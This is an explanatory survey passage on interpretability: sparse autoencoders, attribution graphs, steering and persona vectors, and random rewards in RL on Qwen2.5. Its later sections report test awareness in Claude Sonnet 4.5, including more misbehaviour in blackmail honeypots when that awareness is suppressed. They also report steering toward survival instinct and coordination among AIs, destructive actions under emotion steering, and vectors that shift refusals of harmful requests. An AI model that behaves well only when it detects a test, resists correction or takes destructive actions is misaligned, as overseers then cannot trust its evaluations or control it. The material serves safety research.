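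Even a good description only covers when a feature is active. To find out whether the feature affects the model's output, researchers set it to zero or to a high value while the model runs, an intervention similar to activation patching. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces the successor to Gemma Scope, illustrates this with a set of "pirate" features. The model normally replies that it has no feelings or personal preferences, but with these features turned up, it names plundering for treasure as its favourite activity.

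That is good evidence that the directions are related to pirates. It is weaker evidence about what the features do in ordinary text, where they are never that strong. A company also naturally picks a demonstration that works.

### What Google DeepMind trained

Gemma Scope covers three positions in each layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders for four models:

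| Gemma 2 model | Layers | Positions | Features per autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base | All 26 | All three | 16,384 and 65,536, up to about 1 million in some layers |
| 9B base | All 42 | All three | 16,384 and 131,072, up to about 1 million in some layers |
| 27B base | 10, 22 and 34 | Residual stream | 131,072 |
| 9B chat | 9, 20 and 31 | Residual stream | 16,384 and 131,072 |

The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, though many features probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 autoencoders if versions with different levels of sparsity are counted separately.

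Lieberum and colleagues measured quality by replacing the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and checking how much worse the model predicted text. Errors in the residual stream worsened predictions the most, since all later layers depend on it. The autoencoders did best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, perhaps because their training text was mostly English.

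The autoencoders lose part of every activation they reconstruct. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured the released autoencoders again on Wikipedia text. At layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder with about 16,000 features, of which about 38 were active at a time, left 23% of the variation in activations unexplained. A larger one with about 118 active features left 12% unexplained.

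### The expense that others are spared

The project used more than 20% as much computing power as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Each autoencoder learned from the activations of 4 to 16 billion tokens, which the team saved to disk so it could train several versions on them. For a single position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, 8 billion activations take up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that recomputing the activations would typically have cost at least ten times as much as storing them.

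Using a trained autoencoder takes little compute compared with training one. The smallest autoencoder for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has about 75 million weights, which take up 300 MB at full precision, and halving the precision makes almost no difference to the results. A student can download it, run a few thousand prompts and look up the active features on Neuronpedia, a website with pages for individual features.

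Full coverage also helps researchers follow a computation from layer to layer, which requires autoencoders, or something like them, at every step. Earlier autoencoders for modern models mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and some of the largest were for closed models, so outsiders could not build on them. According to Google DeepMind, researchers used the first Gemma Scope to study hallucination, identify secret information stored in a model and train safer models.

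Gemma Scope saves researchers from training their own autoencoders, but it makes them dependent on Google's choices. Google has not published the training text, so nobody outside the company can repeat the training exactly. Research also concentrates on models that already have autoencoders.

### Later sets for Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen

The successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in base and chat versions. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than 1 trillion parameters.

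To train the first release's chat-model autoencoders, Lieberum and colleagues ran ordinary documents, wrapped in chat formatting, through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. For the second release, McDougall and colleagues started from the base models' autoencoders and trained them further on replies the chat models had written. They also added a penalty on features that activate too often, which eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens.

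The table draws mainly on a comparison in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which adds a set of its own for Qwen3's chat models:

| Set | Models | Positions | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Unpublished |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
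| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Unpublished |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | Unpublished |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers all layers of seven models. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Six of the seven are base models, and the 27B model is a chat model. Researchers can now check a finding from Gemma on two other families without training their own autoencoders, but they have to allow for differences in how each group built its autoencoders.

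### From features to circuits

A sparse autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their circuit for completing names. MLPs are generally hard to trace through because an MLP's output isn't a simple sum of the effects of its inputs.

A transcoder is a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that deals with this problem. It takes in what the MLP takes in and learns to produce what the MLP puts out, again with few active features. The researcher can then use it in place of the MLP. Each feature has a direction that it reads from the residual stream, e, and a direction that it writes to it, d. If the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers are held at the values they had on the original run, the direct effect of feature i on a later feature j is a simple product:

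effect of i on j = fᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i. If fᵢ is 5 and the dot product of the two directions is 0.6, feature i adds 3 to the score that determines whether feature j becomes active.

An attribution graph shows these effects for one prompt. Its nodes represent the input tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens and whatever the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Its edges represent the effects between them. Since a prompt can activate thousands of features, software removes the nodes with little influence on the answer.

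Some concepts seem to be spread over several layers, and single-layer transcoders then represent them repeatedly. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. McDougall and colleagues compared both kinds on Gemma 3 1B with the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the model should complete the abbreviation. The cross-layer version needed fewer nodes to account for the same share of the total influence. But its size grows with the square of the number of layers, and Gemma Scope 2 includes it only for the two smallest models.

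### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic developed attribution graphs on its closed models, and in May 2025 it released software for making them on open-weight models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits the software to participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, who worked with Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia. The first release supported Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, the software can use transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope.

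The library's documentation, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists a tutorial that repeats some of Anthropic's findings and runs on free online hardware. One of the published Gemma graphs is for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model completes the prompt with "Austin", which could come from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin or from an intermediate step that identifies the state as Texas.

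The graph suggests that the intermediate step takes place. Once a person has grouped features with similar labels, the main path reads roughly like this:

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas".
2. Features for "capital" activate features that make the model more likely to name a capital city.
3. Both groups activate features that raise the score of "Austin".

If this account is right, changing the state should change the answer. The researcher runs a similar prompt about Oakland to see which "California" features are active, then returns to the Dallas prompt, turns off the "Texas" features and turns on the "California" ones. The model now answers "Sacramento". The word "Dallas" is still in the prompt, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't be the whole explanation.

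The graph can't explain why a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, because attention patterns are held fixed. A person chose the groups and their names. The graph also describes a version of the model with transcoders in place of MLPs, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the original. Anthropic says only that such graphs partially reveal a model's steps. The Sacramento test is valuable because it changes the behaviour of the original model.

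By mid-2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire were jointly presenting a video course on reading the graphs. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists the course alongside openly available cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

### DeepMind's test on harmful requests

By 2025 there were millions of labelled features, but few cases where they had made a difficult task easier. Smith and colleagues looked for such a case in the detection of harmful requests, which they chose because it matters in practice and can be defined without reference to interpretability.

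Researchers compared two classifiers on layer 20 activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B: a linear probe, which uses all the numbers in the activation, and a sparse probe, which uses only one or a few features from an autoencoder. They expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, since a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

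The training set had 4,046 prompts. The hard test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals) absent from the training set. Some prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

The linear probe scored above 0.99 on the hard test, on the same ROC measure that Conmy and colleagues used for circuits. Classifiers built on a single feature could not fit the training data well. Classifiers built on around 20 features could, and they also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the hard test. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

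Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's full reconstruction, with no limit on the number of features. This probe scored 0.048 lower on the hard test than a probe trained on the original activations. The autoencoder had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, so the choice of features was not the only problem.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran similar comparisons on many more datasets. According to Smith and colleagues, sparse probes won only rarely, mainly when many training labels were wrong and perhaps when there was little data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team reports that promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever it looked harder for a good simple alternative. Autoencoders also did poorly in AxBench, a comparison of steering methods.

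Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by making fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Smith and colleagues suspect that the field has invested too much in them.

### What the negative results leave open

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the failure and can't tell which is right. Gemma may represent harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no single feature for it. Or it may have a clear concept of harmful intent that the autoencoder failed to learn. They are also unsure whether an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe at this task.

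The autoencoders did help in preparing the experiment. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, because every harmful prompt was an instruction. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the autoencoders contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, even though that probe outperformed them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler techniques could also expose such flaws, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest.

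The strongest remaining reason to use sparse autoencoders is exploration. To train a linear probe, a researcher needs labelled examples and must already know what to look for. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, had not thought to look for question marks. Detection of known categories is much easier to score, but it is a poor test of a tool for finding unknown ones. The evidence for exploration consists mostly of individual successes.

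The company's later decisions fit this narrower role. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that fundamental research on autoencoders is still a low priority, but offers the new set as useful to others. McDougall and colleagues hope people will use it for large-scale circuit analysis and for debugging strange behaviour, and are less excited about new autoencoder designs.

### What the features depend on

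Two well-trained autoencoders for the same layer can find different features just because they differ in size, which suggests that features are not simply the model's own concepts. Earlier research had found that a general feature in a small autoencoder seems to split into several specialised features in a larger one. Lieberum and colleagues think the larger one may use its extra capacity for frequent combinations of concepts instead of new concepts. They did not test this, but Gemma Scope includes a series of autoencoders with 16,384 to 524,288 features at one layer so that others can study it.

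Sparse autoencoders can perform nearly as well with far less training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B on different amounts of data. With a hundredth of the full data, an autoencoder preserved 98.4% of the language model's predictive performance, compared with 98.9% for the full amount, and its features scored almost as high for interpretability (0.85 against 0.87). But according to the paper, similar performance doesn't guarantee that the same features will reappear. A group could train a usable autoencoder with relatively little data and still be unable to confirm another group's claim about a particular feature. Gemma Scope 2 includes some autoencoder copies trained from different random starting values, so researchers can check directly whether features reappear.

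*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual automatic scores for feature labels fail to separate trained models from models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing, so a feature whose label scores well may reflect patterns in the text as much as the model's own concepts. Interventions such as the one with Texas and California avoid this problem because they test the effect on a trained model's answer.

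Measured reconstruction error depends on which activations are included. The figures for Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude the tokens that mark the start and end of a text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested a Qwen-Scope autoencoder at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B without excluding anything, and its error was slightly larger than if it had always predicted the average activation. A few enormous activations can dominate the total error, so this result is weak evidence of the autoencoder's quality on ordinary words, and published figures for different sets of autoencoders aren't directly comparable.

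### Gemma 2 before and after chat tuning

Lieberum and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B worked almost as well on the chat version. They suggest that tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already has, and adds a few new ones. A crosscoder can test this idea more directly, since it learns one set of features for two models.

A crosscoder gives each feature a single activation but two directions, one for the base model and one for the chat model. If both directions are long, the models share the feature. If the base direction has shrunk to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model, and a researcher might conclude that tuning created it.

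*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) applied this method to Gemma 2 2B and found that many apparently new features were products of the training loss. The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which for each feature is

fⱼ × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

The penalty causes two errors. One, "complete shrinkage", occurs when the base model uses a concept, but less than the chat model does. Keeping the base direction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error, so training shrinks that direction to zero.

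In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. If the activation is 2 and both directions have length 1, the penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for a shared feature and 2 + 2 = 4 for a base-only feature plus a chat-only feature. The penalty therefore does not favor the shared feature, which is the correct description.

To detect the errors, the study estimated how much each supposedly chat-only feature could help explain the base model's activations. With the L1 penalty, many contributed about as much as features the crosscoder classed as shared. The study also found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

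The correction replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept now uses two of the kept activations instead of one, and short directions no longer incur an extra penalty. With this rule, the remaining chat-only features showed almost no sign of either error.

A researcher using the first crosscoder would have credited chat tuning with concepts that Gemma already had. The corrected version still finds features specific to the chat model, so tuning does seem to add some concepts, at least in a model with 2 billion parameters.

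## Steering vectors: from GPT-2 and Llama to tests of closed models

Google DeepMind amplified "pirate" features from a sparse autoencoder to change how Gemma answers. Researchers who already know which behaviour they want to change can skip the autoencoder and compute a direction for it from example prompts. Adding this direction, called a steering vector, to the model's activations makes the behaviour more or less likely without changing any weights. Researchers developed the method on GPT-2 and Llama 2, and by 2025 Anthropic was steering Claude to see how it behaves when it is less likely to recognise that it is being tested.

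### Subtracting one average from another

A researcher collects prompts that show a behaviour and contrasting prompts that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the residual stream at one layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = (average activation with the behaviour) − (average activation without it)

While the model writes a new answer, the researcher adds the vector to the activation h at that layer, with a chosen strength α:

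h′ = h + αv

A positive α encourages the behaviour and a negative α discourages it.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two questions followed by flattering answers give (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). The same questions followed by candid answers give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector, (3, −1). A new activation of (2, 2) becomes (5, 1) if α is 1 and (−1, 3) if α is −1. If a larger first number leads later layers to produce more flattery, the model flatters more when α is 1 and less when α is −1. But steering also changes the second number, so it affects anything that later layers compute from that number.

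The same α can also have different effects on different prompts. An activation already at (5, 1) becomes (8, 0), even though the model would have flattered without steering. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) calls this a major limitation, because the strength of the vector doesn't fully determine how the steered model behaves.

### Weddings in GPT-2-XL

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed that a single pair of prompts can be enough to steer a model. Using a method they call activation addition, they made a "love" vector by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". In one example, adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to "you are so beautiful". They trace the idea to earlier work on image generators, where researchers added a direction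 that corresponds to smiles.

Their most thorough test used GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a vector that contrasted the word "weddings" with a blank prompt. They added it at different layers and counted how often the model's text contained a wedding-related word. At the best layer, more than 90% of the texts did, compared with about 2% without steering. The vector also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other text.

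Introducing a topic through steering is easy to do and measure. The gains on toxicity were much smaller. In OPT, an open-weight model from Meta, steering lowered an automated toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. In Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108.

### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 Chat

A vector computed from one pair of prompts also captures unrelated differences between them. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. The two prompts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer "A" and the other with "B". One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter,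 took the average difference, and added it at every position after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours and compared the vector with a system prompt, a written instruction that tells the model to show the behaviour. The table gives the average probability that the 13B model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 new questions for each:

| Behaviour | Neither | Prompt only | Vector only | Both |
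|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Accepting correction | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

The vector had a larger effect than the prompt on four of the seven behaviours, and combining the two worked best on five. Sycophancy was the exception, because adding its vector slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have closed the gap.

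The vectors also affected free text. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. The effect again depended on the behaviour. GPT-4's average rating of the 7B model's preference for immediate reward rose from 0.20 with the vector subtracted to 4.38 with it added, but its rating for refusal stayed at about 4.6. Larger multipliers visibly damaged the text, so the researchers limited their size.

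To check for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues gave the 13B model questions from the MMLU knowledge test, reduced to two options each. The unsteered model assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Most vectors changed this by a few hundredths, and the largest drop, to 0.57, came from subtracting the hallucination vector. Guessing would give 0.5, so that drop removed almost half of the model's margin over guessing. The researchers still conclude that steering does not significantly affect performance.

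### Questions that move the wrong way

An average over 50 questions can hide cases where the vector has the opposite of the intended effect. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual questions in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, varied the multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how the gap between the scores of the two answers changed. Steering works on a question if the gap rises with the multiplier and backfires if it falls.

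For every behaviour Tan and colleagues tested, steering backfired on some questions, and in many datasets it backfired on almost half. Part of the variation came from the format. Models were easier to steer towards the target answer when it was "Yes" than when it was "No", and for some behaviours the letter labelling the answer also mattered. These biases remained even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the data. Vectors that worked on the original prompts usually kept working after a change to the system prompt or the user's message, though less well on average.

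*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that a researcher can check before steering. The first is low directional agreement, meaning a low average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences for the individual pairs. In the two-dimensional example, the differences are (2, −1) and (4, −1), and the agreement is 0.99. Differences of (3, 4) and (3, −6) would give the same vector but an agreement of only 0.51, because they point in very different directions. The second sign is a lot of overlap between the activations with and without the behaviour. Both measures correlate with how well steering works.

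### AxBench: steering against asking

A simpler way to make a chat model mention weddings is to ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, and the models had to work each concept into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

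score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall. A zero in any category makes the overall score zero, so a vector that forces the concept into every sentence but ruins the answer gets zero.

The benchmark also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text, using the ROC measure on which guessing gets about 0.5. These are the averages for five of the methods:

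| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another language model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |

The difference between averages was among the best methods for detecting a concept but was far worse than prompting at producing one. A direction that detects a concept reliably may therefore control it poorly. Stronger steering always made the models worse at following the instruction. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Its steering came fairly close to prompting on the 2B model but not on the 9B model, which responded much better to prompts.

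These results differ from those on Llama 2, where the vector often did better than the prompt, but the tests were also different. Panickssery and colleagues used a few prompts of their own and tested on multiple-choice questions in the same format as those used to build the vectors. They also tested dispositions, such as a survival instinct, while AxBench mostly covers topics. Topics are easy to request in a prompt, so AxBench may underestimate how well steering works for traits that are harder to put into an instruction.

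Wu and colleagues admit that the concept list is another weakness, because the automatic labels often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. To get better labels, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, looked for Gemma Scope features that were active mainly on Stack Exchange posts with a particular tag, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

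This shows that some features work much better than AxBench's average suggests. It is weaker evidence that features match fine-tuning, because the LoRA score was measured on AxBench's own concepts. Prompting improved with the simpler labels, and LoRA might have too. Prompting still did better than the features. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model, more useful in research than in a product.

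### Persona vectors on Qwen and Llama

Steering is more naturally applied to character traits than to topics, since a developer may want to remove an unwanted trait. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic or with its funding, computed vectors for traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They tested the vectors on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors*. Adding the "evil" vector led to unethical answers, and adding the sycophancy vector to excessive flattery.

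The newer procedure is automated. According to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The model produces answers with and without the trait, and the vector is again the difference between the average activations of the two groups.

Chen and colleagues also use the vectors to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's character. A researcher can run the same prompts before and after fine-tuning and measure how far the average activation moves along the vector. A shift towards sycophancy means the tuned model may flatter more. Xiao and Aranguri's work supports the general approach, since they used a similar direction to choose which preference pairs to remove when they retrained OLMo 2.

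With a fully open model, researchers can also study when such a direction first appears. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tried to extract the "evil" vector from successive checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. After 4 billion tokens, the model's answers were incoherent, and after 8 billion they were coherent but didn't show the trait. Adding the vector raised the trait's score by 10 points at the 13-billion-token checkpoint and by 20 points at the 29-billion-token checkpoint. The effect at 21 billion tokens was not statistically significant, so the point at which the direction appears is approximate, but it seems to exist very early in pretraining.

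### What preventative steering costs

Subtracting a trait's vector while the model generates text can damage the text, so Chen and Arditi recommend preventative steering instead. The developer *adds* the vector during fine-tuning on data that would teach the model the unwanted trait. Suppose the data favour activations 3 units further towards flattery. If the vector already supplies those 3 units, the model can fit the data with little change to its weights. Removing the vector after training should then remove most of the flattery.

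Chen and Arditi favour the method because it preserves MMLU scores. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether it also preserves refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that brings out hallucination or sycophancy, with the vector at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of runs, and the text stayed coherent. Compliance with harmful requests changed a great deal when they used the hallucination vector:

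| Model | Harmful requests answered, no vector | Harmful requests answered, strength 3 | Hallucination trait, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector affected refusals much more than hallucination, which remained common in all three models. The change in refusals was in a safe direction here, perhaps because the hallucination data had weakened the models' refusals and the vector partly prevented that.

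The sycophancy vector caused smaller and less consistent changes. In Llama, the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one benchmark but fell on another. In Qwen2.5 14B, the share did not change on the first benchmark but rose from 42% to 59% on the second. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small differences may be due to chance. The hallucination results, which a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed, are too large and consistent to be chance.

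### Suppressing test awareness in Claude

Outsiders can't steer Claude because they can't access its activations. Anthropic can, and it has used steering in safety tests to find out whether the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Ordinary tests leave this question open. If so, the model's good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to what it does in real use.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a model it released in 2025, has a section on inhibiting the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Anthropic studied the effects in honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and in longer conversations with an auditor. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some of the steering directions were sparse autoencoder features related to tests, and others came from contrasting prompts that described a scenario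 as fictional or real.

Features for "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. They were also active when the model read emails designed to lead it into blackmail. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model mentioned much less often that it might be in a test, and sometimes misbehaved more.

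The simplest reading is that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. But steering also has side effects: stronger vectors made Gemma worse at following instructions, and a hallucination vector changed how often Llama and Qwen refused requests. Some of the extra misbehaviour could therefore come from disturbing the model in general, not from suppressing its recognition of tests. Comparing the results with those from unrelated vectors of the same size helps to separate these causes. A model may also still recognise a test after it stops mentioning it.

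More recently, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering along them. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports that steering with vectors for positive emotions made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. It also describes automated monitoring of training transcripts, in which a feature for guilt and shame was active while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

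### Borrowed methods and similar ones

Anthropic's tests resemble the earlier research on open-weight models, but resemblance alone is weak evidence of borrowing. Subtracting one average from another is simple enough for several groups to think of, and Turner and colleagues note that another team independently developed a similar method in 2023. The use of autoencoder features for steering in the Sonnet 4.5 tests could have come entirely from inside Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 by fixing individual features at chosen values.

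The link is better documented for vectors from contrasting prompts. Panickssery, Tong and Hubinger listed Anthropic as their affiliation on the Llama 2 paper, as MacDiarmid did on the GPT-2 paper. Most of the questions used to make the Llama 2 vectors came from datasets that Anthropic had published. So people at Anthropic knew the method well and had helped develop it on open-weight models about two years before the company tested Sonnet 4.5. The earlier work probably informed those tests, though the testers may not have taken their method from either paper.

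*Persona Vectors*, by researchers with ties to Anthropic, a closed laboratory, used Qwen and Llama for its experiments. Tang and colleagues could therefore test preventative steering on the same two models, and they found that it affected refusals. *Persona Vectors* does not show that Anthropic trains Claude with preventative steering.

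## Qwen2.5 and random rewards: do findings carry over to other models?

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, on which researchers tested persona vectors, became the usual choice for open research on reinforcement learning in 2025 because they reason well for their size and anyone can train them. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that one Qwen2.5 model improved at mathematics almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones. Random rewards did little for Llama and Olmo. Researchers who test a new training method only on Qwen2.5 may therefore credit the method with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

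### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model of RLHF with a program that checks answers. In mathematics, the model writes a solution, and the program gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The most common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a relative of PPO that does without the critic. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, often 16, and GRPO compares each solution's reward r with the rest of the group:

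advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the tokens in the others.

### Rewards without correct answers

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with each of five rewards. They measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

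| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answer | The most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

Many of the incorrect answers are close to the right one, so rewarding them may still favour mostly sound reasoning. This can't explain the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss, which don't depend on the solution.

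Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. Olmo 2 7B improved substantially only with correct answers, and the Llama models improved little or got worse with spurious rewards. The team also tried two of other groups' published methods, one that rewards the majority answer on the test questions themselves and one that trains on a single solved example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often produced no gain on the other families.

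### Python and clipping

Shao and colleagues read Qwen2.5-Math's solutions to find out what sets the model apart. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of the solutions contained Python code. The model could not run this code, so it wrote down what the output would be. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%.

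This suggests that training made a useful habit more frequent without teaching the model any mathematics. To test this, the researchers skipped the training and forced the models to begin every solution with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Usual start | Forced to start with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
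| Olmo 2 7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

A one-sentence prompt to use Python gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B about 70% of the gain from random rewards, but it made the other three models worse. Python use is only part of the explanation. When the researchers rewarded only solutions without code, the format reward stopped working, but the reward for incorrect answers worked as well as before on MATH-500.

Random rewards can strengthen a habit even though their average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a safeguard that GRPO takes from PPO. Clipping limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Above the upper limit, a positive advantage no longer pushes the probability up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below the lower limit, only a positive advantage has an effect. Between the limits, the upward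 and downward pushes from random rewards cancel out on average.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with two examples how this becomes a bias. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. This token is never corrected downward but can be corrected upward, so training tends to strengthen what the model already prefers.

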